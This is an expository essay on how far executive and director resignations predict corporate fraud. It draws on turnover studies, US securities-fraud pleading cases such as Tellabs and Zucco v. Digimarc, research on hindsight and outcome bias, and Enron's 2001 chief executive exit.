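An exit has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.6, but outsiders usually also know the person's job, the date, the reason the company gave and often where the person went next. A detail strengthens the signal if it is more common among exits from firms with misconduct than among exits from clean firms. Suppose that a detail accompanies 30% of exits from firms with misconduct and 10% of exits from clean ones (invented numbers). It would triple the likelihood ratio of a surprise exit, from 1.2 to 3.6, and raise the probability of a restatement for irregularities within a year from 1.9% to 5.4%.

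For most of the details that people find suspicious, no study cited here measures both percentages. The evidence is better for some details than for others.

### Access to the facts

Outside directors get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to monitor. Audit committee members also hear from the outside auditor. *How Boards Use Auditor-Provided, Non-Public Information in Overseeing Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) explains that the auditor must tell them about misstatements it found and required management to correct. Investors may never learn of these errors.

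If access matters, audit committee members should time their exits better than other directors. Jagannathan, Krishnamurthy and Spizman (2021), in *Board committees and director departures*, found this pattern only among committee members who also sat on other companies' boards. Their departures coincided with a decline in earnings quality. Other directors did not appear to time their exits this way.

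Jagannathan and colleagues attribute the pattern more to a preference for a "quiet life" and a wish to avoid lawsuits than to concern for reputation. A director with those motives may leave because of messy accounts and long meetings without having seen any fraud. If the auditor has already made management correct the errors, the published accounts are right and the exit is a false positive.

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied 52 press announcements of outside directors' resignations between 1990 and 2003 and classed half as related to conflict. The directors in those 26 cases were more likely to be finance professionals and to sit on the audit or pay committee. The companies they left had falling sales and rising accruals, which can mean that management is inflating profits. The sample is small and the study didn't count later misconduct, so it can't be used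 to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Before or after the news

Many of the largest gaps in turnover, for directors as for finance chiefs, appear only after the news is public, when they are too late to warn anyone and private access presumably matters less. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, a study of 409 companies that restated earnings between 1997 and 2001, reports that 48% of directors left within three years of a restatement that lowered profits, compared with 33% at firms with similar performance. In *A Changing of the Guard*, Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006) found that chief executives and finance chiefs at restating firms were more than twice as likely to leave as their counterparts at matched firms. Directors and audit committee members were each about 70% more likely to leave.

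The highest figure of this kind comes from *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which tracked all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most were explicitly fired. This figure is no use for forecasting because it covers only people the authorities had already identified, many of whom may have lost their jobs because of the investigation.

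A chief executive's exit after a restatement can still help an outsider judge how serious the restatement is. *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) cites a study by Hennes, Leone and Miller that found a chief executive turnover rate of 49% when the restatement was for irregularities and 8% when it corrected innocuous errors. The likelihood ratio is about 6, far higher than for any exit before the news. If one restatement in five were for irregularities (an invented share), learning that the chief executive had left would raise the probability of irregularities from 20% to about 60%. The ratio is probably so high because by then the board has looked into the accounts and is acting on what it found.

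### Flight, dismissal and repair

Three different events can produce the same short announcement. An insider may have left because she expected trouble, the board may have dismissed her for causing it, or the company may be replacing people, guilty or not, to show investors and regulators that it has changed. Marcel and Cowen (2014), in *Cleaning house or jumping ship?*, describe a similar ambiguity when outside directors leave after a fraud, since the board may be repairing the company's reputation or the directors may be protecting their own.

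Flight suggests that something is still concealed, while a dismissal suggests that the board already knows and that the misconduct may have stopped. Repair usually follows a public scandal, so it adds little to a search for hidden misconduct, and people who had nothing to do with the scandal may lose their jobs.

The best evidence on chief executives concerns dismissal. Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata (2012), in *Internal corporate governance, CEO turnover, and earnings management*, found that the more a firm managed its earnings, the more likely its chief executive was to be forced out, and the sooner it happened. They found no such relation for voluntary exits. The link held whether the firm performed well or badly, and whether its accounting choices raised or lowered reported profits. It also held after accounting for restatements and regulatory action, so it doesn't depend only on cases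 that had become public scandals. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), they add that aggressive earnings management in one year was associated with a higher chance of dismissal in the next, and that the results for finance chiefs were similar.

Hazarika and colleagues linked manipulated earnings only to forced exits. A filter for surprise departures like Fahlenbrach and colleagues' model, applied to chief executives, would discard many of those exits.

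A forced exit is still far from proof of misconduct. Earnings management includes a lot of legal discretion over when to record revenue and costs, and boards dismiss many chief executives for poor results. Outsiders also have to judge which exits were forced, and even careful coders sometimes disagree.

A change of chief executive can also distort the accounts by itself. According to *Big baths around turnovers* (2023), new chief executives have an incentive to take a "big bath", pushing profits down at the start and blaming the old management. The study found this was less likely if the outgoing chief executive stayed on the board. It attributes this to monitoring by the predecessor, though boards may also be more willing to keep a predecessor whose accounts they trust.

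In Korea, some CEOs also distorted earnings before they left. *Earnings Management Surrounding CEO Turnover* compared 317 CEO changes between 2001 and 2008 with 634 firms that had none. Departing CEOs inflated earnings only when the company forced them out and promoted an insider to replace them. A sharp fall in profits after an exit may therefore reflect the old CEO's exaggeration, the new one's big bath, or a real decline in the business.

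### Money given up and no job to go to

An insider who gives up a lot of money to leave, such as shares that would have vested within months, probably wants to leave badly, so people often find such an exit more suspicious. But the reason may be exhaustion, a quarrel or a rival employer who offers to make up the loss. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher would need to know how much people give up when they leave firms without misconduct, and no study cited here measures this.

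Gao and colleagues found that outside directors with larger shareholdings were more likely to leave during a fraud, and Dewally and Peck found larger shareholdings among directors who left over conflict. But a director who resigns can generally keep shares she already owns, so a large stake gives her a reason to worry about the company without making it expensive to leave.

Evidence on leaving without another job is just as thin. Such exits are common among chief executives, which limits their value as a warning sign. Gentry and colleagues classified 4,141 departures, of which 1,831 were for reasons other than retirement, illness or death. Only 117 of those 1,831 were for a new opportunity, so about 94% were for other reasons, though some of these executives may have had a job lined up anyway. If 90% of those leaving clean firms had nothing lined up, this feature could multiply the likelihood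 ratio by at most 1.1 (100% / 90%). It could be more informative for people in their thirties or forties, who seldom leave a senior job without another one, but that also needs measuring.

### Stated reasons

The clearest warning would be a director publicly saying that she is leaving because the company is doing something wrong. But US companies almost never report a disagreement, even since the disclosure rules tightened in 2004. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, searched 54,404 filings from 2016 to 2024 by companies currently in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, and companies attributed only 4 of them (0.1%) to a disagreement. In those cases, the conflict had often become public before the filing. The sample omits companies that collapsed or left the index, so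 the true share may be somewhat higher.

Independent directors in India also very rarely voice disagreement with management when they resign. Banka and Chaliawala (2025) reported in *Mint* that 22 did so over six years, a period in which more than 3,100 left for reasons other than retirement, death or the end of a term.

Four cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but a rough calculation suggests how often fraud causes an exit without a disclosed disagreement. By Gao and colleagues' estimates, about 6% of outside directors' departures are from firms with a fraud in progress, and the fraud causes about 37% of those. That is 2.2% of all departures, or about 80 of the 3,825. The rates come from an earlier period and don't cover executives, so 80 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, if all four disclosed disagreements were about fraud, companies disclosed a disagreement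 in about one in twenty of the exits that fraud caused.

Eckstein and Granov describe two departures where the filing cited no disagreement but later reports did. Peter Thiel, a director of Meta, reportedly raised his frustrations with its metaverse policy at the board meeting before he left. Dave Morton, Tesla's chief accounting officer, resigned after less than a month. Later reports said he felt executives had neglected his concerns about taking the company private. Morton's exit had nearly every feature that outsiders look for, including his role, his access and the abrupt timing. But Thiel's reported dispute was about strategy and Morton's was about a proposed transaction, so the filings would not have reported false accounts even if they had disclosed these disputes.

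Directors have several reasons to keep quiet. Other boards may avoid someone known as a troublemaker, and a public accusation can lower the value of the director's own shares. Two Delaware court decisions, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, have made directors worry that resigning in protest could breach their duties to shareholders. Companies, which write the filings, want to avoid lawsuits and a fall in the share price. Their wording is hard to interpret, since 293 of the 500 firms used three or more different phrases for the same event, such as "resign", "leave", "retire" and "not stand for re-election".

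The reasons directors give for leaving are often hard to check. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Do independent directors tell the truth*, found that independent directors were more likely to resign when weak performance lay ahead, and that the evidence was consistent with their hiding this behind harmless, unverifiable explanations. Investors reacted negatively but not strongly enough. In an earlier version of the study, vague, unverifiable or missing reasons went with poor results both before and after the exit. This is good evidence that "personal reasons" can be a cover story, but mostly for bad results. Neither version measures how often misconduct followed.

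Some directors who say they are leaving because they are too busy are telling the truth. *Market Evidence on Investor Preference for Fewer Directorships* (2019) followed directors who gave up one board seat and kept others. They took on more responsibility at the companies where they stayed, and share prices at those companies rose on news of the resignation, especially when it freed up more of the director's time. Dewally and Peck also found no sign of inflated earnings at companies whose departing directors gave this reason. Unlike "personal reasons," this excuse can be checked by an outsider, who can see whether the director keeps her other seats and does more there.

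Investors distinguish between reasons for leaving. In Dewally and Peck's sample, share prices fell 3.1% on average over three days when the reason was related to conflict, several times the 0.4% to 0.7% fall that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found around surprise exits generally. But the conflict group includes the roughly 13% of announcements that gave no reason, and some others in the group followed an investigation already under way. In the six months afterwards, the conflict firms changed managers more often and their shares beat the market, so at least some of these resignations were followed by improvement.

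Changes in disclosure rules can also produce a false trend. Dewally and Peck cite a study by Agrawal and Chen in which resignations over disputes more than doubled after the 2004 rule took effect. A rise in stated disagreements may occur because companies have to report more of them. Public resignation letters, such as those from staff at AI labs, depend on what people feel free to say.

### Why clusters mislead

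Several senior exits in one year look as if something must be driving people out, but chance produces such runs regularly. Take a company with ten senior executives, each with a 15% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them leave is

C(10, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from ten. This gives 19.7% for no exits, 34.7% for one and 27.6% for two. In the remaining 18% of years, three or more leave. Among 500 such companies, about 90 would have a cluster of this size every year, and any one company would have a 63% chance of at least one such year in five. Someone who picks the worst twelve months on a timeline, instead of a calendar year, will find still more.

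Real exits are correlated, which makes large clusters much more common than they would be if exits were independent. Suppose the company gets a new chief executive in 11% of years, and that each of the ten executives then has a 40% chance of leaving (an invented figure). To keep the average at 15%, each executive's chance of leaving in other years must be 11.9%.

| Exits in one year | Probability if exits are independent | Probability with changes of chief executive | Share of these clusters that come with a new chief executive |
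|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 18.0% | 18.7% | 49% |
| Five or more | 1.0% | 4.4% | 93% |

At any one company, five executives would leave in the same year by chance about once a century. If the company occasionally changes its chief executive, this happens about once every 23 years, even though the average executive is no more likely to leave.

If a new chief executive replaces people at the same rate in honest and dishonest companies, five exits after the appointment add no evidence of misconduct once an observer knows about the appointment. The useful evidence is the previous chief executive's departure. If the board forced that person out for manipulating earnings, the whole cluster traces back to misconduct, but it still counts as one forced exit.

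Directors also leave together. Dewally and Peck's 52 announcements covered 69 directors, with as many as four leaving at once. Four directors who sign one letter have probably discussed the same facts, and may all be relying on what one of them saw. Their agreement makes a mistake about those facts somewhat less likely, but it is much weaker evidence than four people reaching the same conclusion separately.

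A cluster of departures would be harder to explain innocently if the people who left, such as the finance chief, the head of internal audit and the audit committee's chair, had separate sources of information, and if no merger, relocation or new chief executive could account for the departures. This argument rests only on arithmetic, since no study cited here compares how often such clusters occur at clean and crooked firms.

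### Misconduct without exits

Many of the people responsible for misreporting keep their jobs even after outsiders find out. Beneish and colleagues found that 244 of 427 chief executives associated with intentional misreporting (57%) kept their jobs after the market discovered it, though not all of these executives were necessarily to blame. In the studies the paper cites, turnover ranges from 29% among founders who ran their companies to 88% among chief executives whom the SEC named in court filings.

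Beneish and colleagues checked for changes of chief executive until two years after the misreporting was discovered. About 43% of chief executives left firms that the market knew had misreported. At the ordinary rate of 11.1% a year, about 21% would leave within two years, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 2. The ratio is presumably lower before the discovery, when boards are under less pressure.

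Boards weigh the trouble of replacing a chief executive against the harm of keeping one. Beneish and colleagues found that boards were more likely to keep founders, and more likely to fire chief executives who had a poor record before the misreporting or who had an obvious successor on the board. According to research they cite, some boards protect a founder by making the finance chief the scapegoat. An outsider who sees the finance chief leave might then suspect the wrong person. Some founders resign as chief executive but remain as chair, so an announced exit can leave the founder in a leading role.

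Directors' personal interests also affect whether they keep the chief executive. When outside directors, like the chief executive, had sold unusually large amounts of stock during the misreporting period, they were 15.1% more likely to keep him. Beneish and colleagues infer that these directors were sharing information with the chief executive and trusted his judgement. If so, some of the insiders best placed to raise an alarm had profited from staying quiet.

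Witnesses to fraud often stay too. Most outside directors stayed at the fraud firms Gao and colleagues studied, though many presumably knew nothing. Others may have known and stayed to fix the problem, or because they thought an unexplained resignation would draw more attention to them than remaining on the board.

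## How US courts weigh resignations as evidence of fraud

Shareholders who sue a company for fraud sometimes cite departures that happened while its accounts were wrong. A judge must then decide whether those departures suggest an intent to deceive investors. One federal appeals court has set out a test that compares them with ordinary turnover.

### What investors must plead

Most investor fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. Besides showing that the accounts were false, investors must prove *scienter*, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive them. The appeals courts that have considered the question accept recklessness too, though they differ on how extreme it must be. A company can therefore admit that it misstated its profits and still defeat the suit.

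Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 to curb abusive suits, and it made all of these suits harder to bring. A complaint must now state specific facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. Donelson and Prentice (2012), in *Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5*, call pleading requirements "the keys to the courthouse". The Act also bars plaintiffs from using discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, while a motion to dismiss is pending, so investors' lawyers have to build a complaint from public records and whatever former employees will tell them. Resignations are public, which presumably helps explain why they turn up in complaints.

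The Act did not define "strong inference." Congress wanted a uniform standard, but the appeals courts disagreed about what it required, according to *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

### At least as compelling as innocence

The Supreme Court settled the meaning of "strong inference" in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Shareholders of Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic equipment, alleged that its chief executive had said demand for two products was strong while knowing it was weak. The appeals court let the suit proceed because a reasonable person could infer intent from the alleged facts. The Supreme Court held that this test was too lenient. A judge must take the alleged facts as true, consider them together, and weigh innocent explanations against guilty ones. The suit survives only if the inference of scienter is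 "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

The justices attached no numbers to this standard, but it resembles a requirement that the odds of intent be at least even, given the alleged facts. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted a slightly stricter test, in which guilt had to be the more plausible explanation. If a jade falcon disappeared from a room that only A and B could enter, he argued, nobody would call it a strong inference that B was the thief. He doubted, though, that the difference would change many results. Justice John Paul Stevens would have required only probable cause, a standard from criminal law, because he thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make a civil case harder to start than a criminal one.

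The threshold for acting on a weak signal should depend on the harm done by each kind of error. A threshold of even odds makes sense if dismissing a sound suit does as much harm as letting an unsound one continue. If turning away a defrauded investor is worse, the threshold should be lower.

The case then went back to the appeals court, where the suit survived again. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*, Posner (2008) found it "exceedingly unlikely" that senior managers had made the false statements about the company's most important products by mistake. In February 2001 the company told investors that one product was "still going strong", though its largest customer had halved its orders for that product in January. The company had not shipped any units of the other. Posner's account of the complaint mentions no resignations.

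Posner compares the reasoning to a medical diagnosis. A patient with abdominal pain suspects that a recent operation caused it, but many other causes are possible, so the inference is weak. If tests then rule out everything except the operation and an ulcer, and the doctor is 99% sure it was the operation, the inference is strong. In Bayesian terms, ruling out innocent causes lowers the probability of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent, which raises the likelihood ratio.

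### Four departures from Digimarc

Digimarc, an Oregon company that made secure identity documents such as driving licences, announced in September 2004 that it had probably overstated its earnings for six quarters. It had recorded some software costs as assets instead of expenses, and the overstatement came to about $2.7 million. Zucco Partners, an investor that had bought fifty shares, sued within 15 days. The parties disputed only whether the errors were deliberate.

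In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp*, the third version of Zucco's complaint listed four departures among its evidence of intent. Bybee (2009), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave none of them much weight.

| Who left | When | The court's objection |
|---|---|---|
| E. K. Ranjit, finance chief | Early 2004 | The complaint did not give his age, his length of service or whether he had another opportunity |
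| Susan Scacchi, a controller (senior accountant) | After six weeks in the job | The claim that she left over ethics was vague hearsay |
| Diana King, a controller | Late 2003 | The claim about ethics was vague hearsay here too, and the complaint did not describe normal turnover among controllers |
| KPMG, the outside auditor | June 2005, about ten weeks after the restatement | KPMG was partly responsible for the failure to control the accounts |

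Bybee accepted that resignations can sometimes be evidence of scienter. When someone leaves shortly before or after a restatement, the court assumes that the restatement caused the exit, and the plaintiff must plead facts that refute this. For any other exit, the plaintiff must give enough information to tell "a suspicious change in personnel" from "a benign one". The court will always favor the innocent explanation unless the exit was uncharacteristic of the company's usual hiring and firing or came with suspicious circumstances.

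The rule matches how the Ninth Circuit treats share sales by executives. A sale is suspicious only if it is dramatically out of line with the executive's earlier trading, so a complaint that omits the trading history fails on this point. In an earlier case that Bybee discusses, the court found a strong inference from executives' pay. America West, an airline, had given its executive officers no stock options one year and hundreds of thousands the next. A complaint about resignations would need to show a similar contrast with the past.

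Research on surprise departures uses largely the same reasoning. The missing facts about Ranjit are the kind that Fahlenbrach and colleagues include in their model of director turnover. At the 16% annual turnover rate for finance chiefs at large companies, about 20% of companies without fraud would lose one during the 15 months that the suit covered, so Ranjit's retirement alone would not be unusual at one of them.

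The second rule has a weakness because it uses the company's own past as the baseline. If misconduct drives people out year after year, each new exit will look typical. Digimarc may be an example. One of Zucco's confidential witnesses had held a controller's job in the same division from December 2001 to mid-2002, and Scacchi later lasted six weeks. Two short stays could mean that the job was unpleasant, or that both people disliked what they saw. Comparing Digimarc with similar companies would reveal unusual turnover in either case, but not the reason for it.

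Scacchi's exit was the most suspicious of the four. One confidential witness said she had objected when Ranjit ordered last-minute entries that increased the payroll costs recorded as assets. Another said she had announced that she was leaving because her supervisors had asked her to do things she considered unethical. A forecaster would take even secondhand accounts like these seriously, since people who leave for ordinary reasons rarely say such things. Bybee discounted them because the witnesses were repeating what others had told them and the complaint did not specify the entries. Zucco could not compel Scacchi to testify before the case ended.

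After rejecting each allegation separately, the court considered them together, as *Tellabs* requires. Digimarc had bought a large division from Polaroid in 2001 and was struggling to merge the accounting systems. The judges found it more plausible that the company was overwhelmed than that it had faked its figures to look slightly better. They affirmed the dismissal and refused to let Zucco amend its complaint again. Their original opinion, from January 2009, had required fraud to be a more compelling explanation than the innocent one, as Scalia had wanted. Four weeks later they corrected this to "at least as compelling", which did not change the result.

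### Exits that a restatement causes

The rule on exits near a restatement is right for a forecaster, for whom an exit that the restatement caused comes too late.

By the time a judge considers the case, the restatement has already happened, and the judge must decide whether the errors were deliberate. An exit after the restatement can be strong evidence that they were. For chief executives, the figures from Hennes, Leone and Miller give a likelihood ratio of about 6. Only 8% left after a restatement that corrected innocuous errors. This suggests that boards do not routinely dismiss a chief executive just because mistakes happened on his watch, although the Ninth Circuit presumes this innocent explanation.

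At that ratio, a chief executive's exit meets the Supreme Court's threshold if the chance of irregularities was about 14% before the exit. But irregularities at a company don't prove that a particular executive knew of them, and a board may dismiss him for failing to supervise whoever did. Researchers may also have labelled some restatements as irregularities because a regulator was investigating, and an innocent executive can lose his job because of an investigation.

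The same figures favour Digimarc, because Zucco's list of departures did not include the chief executive, Bruce Davis. If he stayed, as 51% of chief executives did after irregularities and 92% did after innocuous errors, the likelihood ratio is about 0.55. That would lower a 20% probability of irregularities to 12%.

### Fraud by hindsight

Judges distrusted this kind of after-the-fact reasoning long before 1995. In 1978 Henry Friendly, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, wrote in *Denny v. Barber* of "fraud by hindsight". The phrase describes a complaint that infers an earlier lie from a later disappointment. Such a complaint might argue that because a company was optimistic in January and its sales collapsed in June, it must have been lying in January. The New York court later justified its "strong inference" requirement as a way to keep such complaints out, and Congress borrowed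 the requirement's wording for the 1995 Act.

*Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) reports that courts routinely tell investors they cannot rely on allegations of fraud by hindsight. In effect, courts disfavour bad outcomes as evidence of fraud. The doctrine draws on the idea of hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

An outcome is still evidence of fraud if it is more likely after a lie than after an honest mistake. Suppose that sales later collapse at 80% of companies that hid weak demand and at 20% of companies whose optimism was sincere (invented numbers), a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 4% of optimistic companies are lying, a collapse raises the probability that a company lied to 14%, and a judge would be right to dismiss a complaint that alleged nothing else. If other facts had already raised that probability to 25%, the collapse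 would raise it to 57%, and a judge who ignored the collapse would dismiss a suit that should survive.

A lawyer who already knows about the bad news can search the whole period of false accounts for anyone who resigned. The resignations happened before the news, but the lawyer chooses which ones to list in hindsight. If about 53% of companies lose a senior insider in a year, as the turnover figures suggested, then about 61% lose one within 15 months, so a search over that period would find a departure at most honest companies.

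Critics say that strict pleading rules also shut out people who have been defrauded. President Bill Clinton vetoed the 1995 Act, but Congress overrode his veto. Weiss, in *The New Securities Fraud Pleading Requirement*, reports that Clinton's first objection was to the pleading rule, which he thought would block sound claims. The Supreme Court concedes in a footnote to its Tellabs ruling that any heightened pleading rule can end a claim that might have reached a jury with evidence from discovery, but it held only that Congress has the power to accept that loss.

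The problem is worst where proof of intent exists only in the company's files, because investors must show intent before they can get those files. Insiders who resign usually give no reason, so an exit caused by fraud will often look "benign" at this stage. The standard is also hard to predict. Donelson and Prentice surveyed cases against auditors and found a "muddled mess" that gave neither side much guidance on which allegations would survive (*Scienter Pleading and Rule 10b-5*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013).

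No one knows how many sound claims the rule ends, for the same reason that undetected fraud is hard to count. Dismissal stops the search for evidence but is not a finding that the company was honest.

### The judge's odds and the forecaster's

Judges and forecasters both need the exit's likelihood ratio, but they start from different odds. A forecaster watching all listed companies starts with a 1.57% chance that any given company will restate for irregularities within a year, and would need a likelihood ratio of 63 to reach even odds. A judge has one accused company, often after it has admitted false accounts. If the chance of intent is already 20%, a ratio of 4 is enough, and at 40% a ratio of 1.5 is enough. A director's surprise exit has a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4, which would fall short in both cases but could tip a very close one.

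The judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but the plaintiff chooses which facts to include and has no reason to list the executives who stayed. The Ninth Circuit requires plaintiffs to include details of normal turnover, which gives the judge part of the comparison that would otherwise be missing.

Insurers have a third use for the signal. The D&O Diary's *Surprise Director Resignations and Securities Litigation Risk* (2010) reported a draft by Fahlenbrach and colleagues in which a surprise exit raised the probability of a securities class action by 31% to 35%. The article, written by someone who had worked for an insurer of directors and officers, suggested that insurers might take such exits into account. The 2015 version of the study implies a smaller rise of about 24%, from roughly 3.7% to 4.6% a year. An insurer with thousands of policies can profit from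 that by charging these companies slightly more, even though 95% of them will not face a suit that year. A judge must either let a claim proceed or dismiss it, and so cannot make a similarly small adjustment.

The courts' treatment of exits may also affect the research. If lawyers sue more readily when a finance chief has left, or judges let more of those suits survive, companies with exits will be over-represented among the firms researchers classify as fraudulent. Gao and colleagues selected their fraud firms from shareholder lawsuits, so this could explain part of the gap they found in director turnover.

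## Hindsight bias in accounts of scandals

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once people know it. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. A lawyer who searches a period of false accounts for resignations and a reader of a scandal's history both already know the outcome. Hindsight bias can make a resignation that gave outsiders almost no information at the time look like an obvious warning.

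Histories of scandals would mislead even a reader without this bias, because their authors choose companies that collapsed.

### Judgements made after the fact

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account stopped before the war ended. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account with an added last sentence, which reported a different outcome to each group as fact. Three of the four sentences were false.

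In Fischhoff's experiment, students who did not know the outcome of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Reporting a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its judged probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report roughly doubled the judged odds, whereas a surprise exit multiplies the real odds of a restatement by only 1.2 to 1.4. Knowing the outcome can therefore distort a reader's judgement by more than the exit should have changed it.

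The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 if they had read that the British won, 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 if they had read neither. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A resignation can likewise seem more important once a company has collapsed.

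Fischhoff told another 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but the average distortion fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. A further 94 students guessed what people who did not know the outcome had answered, and they were off by 8.7 points. In a separate study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

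Some of this change could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff acknowledges. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise their estimate after the Gurkhas win a fifth. But students who were told opposite outcomes each rated the outcome they were given as more likely, and they can't all have learned something true about the war.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two attempts failed. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12 standard deviations across all its comparisons. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski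 and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's 10.8 points may be too high for a typical reader.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found a large hindsight bias in an experiment about blame. They asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge.

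In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, one group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% voted to hire the operator. The other group heard it at a trial after a flood, with instructions to consider only what the city had known when it decided, and 57% held the city liable. The observed gap was 33 points, but the groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 55. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone. But professionals show the bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which 84 German judges assessed a negligence case either with or without knowing its outcome.

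People may show hindsight bias without knowing the outcome. *I knew it all along*, a doctoral dissertation, found in two studies that a plausible guess about what had happened biased people about as much as definite knowledge did. Someone who already suspects a company of fraud may therefore read its old resignations as if the fraud were proven.

Someone who thinks a resignation made a past fraud obvious will also expect to spot the next one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work since Fischhoff's paper, describes this kind of misplaced confidence as one of the bias's main dangers.

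### Was she right to leave?

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known. It can occur even when the person judging knows the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70.

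Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), showing each person only one outcome. The outcome's effect on how people rated the decision was larger than in the original study, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among people who thought outcomes should not count.

Suppose two finance chiefs resign after identical arguments about how to record revenue. If only one company later collapses, readers will probably admire the finance chief who left it and may call the other difficult. They may also assume that everyone who stayed at the collapsed company was foolish or complicit.

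An outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, as Baron and Hershey point out. Outsiders rarely know what a departing insider had seen, so a fraud revealed later does make it more likely that she had seen something. But by Gao and colleagues' figures, the fraud accounts for only about 37% of the early departures of outside directors at fraud firms, so a reader who assumes that all of those directors knew about it will be wrong about most of them.

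### Counting only the companies that collapsed

The table scales the estimates for surprise exits from Fahlenbrach and colleagues' study to 10,000 firm-years.

| | Restatement for irregularities within a year | No such restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise exit | 25 | 1,285 |
| No surprise exit | 132 | 8,558 |

Stories about an insider whose resignation foreshadowed a scandal all come from the 25 cases in which a restatement followed a surprise exit. The 132 other restatements may become famous too, but there was no surprise exit beforehand to write about. Hardly anyone writes about the 1,285 surprise exits without a later restatement, or about the 8,558 years with neither.

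The 25 stories would read the same whatever the size of the other cells. If only 13 surprise exits had come without a restatement, instead of 1,285, two-thirds of surprise exits would have preceded one. With 13,000, the share would have been about one in 500. Collecting more stories from the same cell, however well researched, can't show which share is correct.

A researcher who studies every collapsed company, including those that no senior insider left, can at least estimate recall. That estimate can also mislead, because the researcher chooses how far back to look for exits. At the turnover rates given earlier, about 90% of companies would lose a senior insider within three years, whether or not anything was wrong.

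Hindsight bias is an error of judgement and selection on the outcome is a defect in the sample, so correcting one does not correct the other. A reader who knows only the 25 stories can't estimate precision, even if she has no hindsight bias. With all 10,000 records, a researcher can still misjudge which exits looked suspicious at the time, especially if she relies on press coverage written after the scandal.

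### Enron in August 2001

On 14 August 2001 Enron, an energy trading company, announced that its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, was resigning for personal reasons. He was 47 and had held the job for six months. In October the company reported a quarterly loss of $618 million, in November it restated several years of profits, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Skilling of fraud and conspiracy in 2006. When the events are told in this order, his resignation looks like the start of the collapse.

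Investors who heard of Skilling's resignation in August had a plausible innocent explanation. Enron's shares had lost about half their value in a year, and chief executives leave more often when shares do badly. Skilling told a reporter that week that he would not have felt the pressure to leave if the share price had held up. His exit also looked voluntary, and Hazarika and colleagues linked manipulated earnings only to forced exits.

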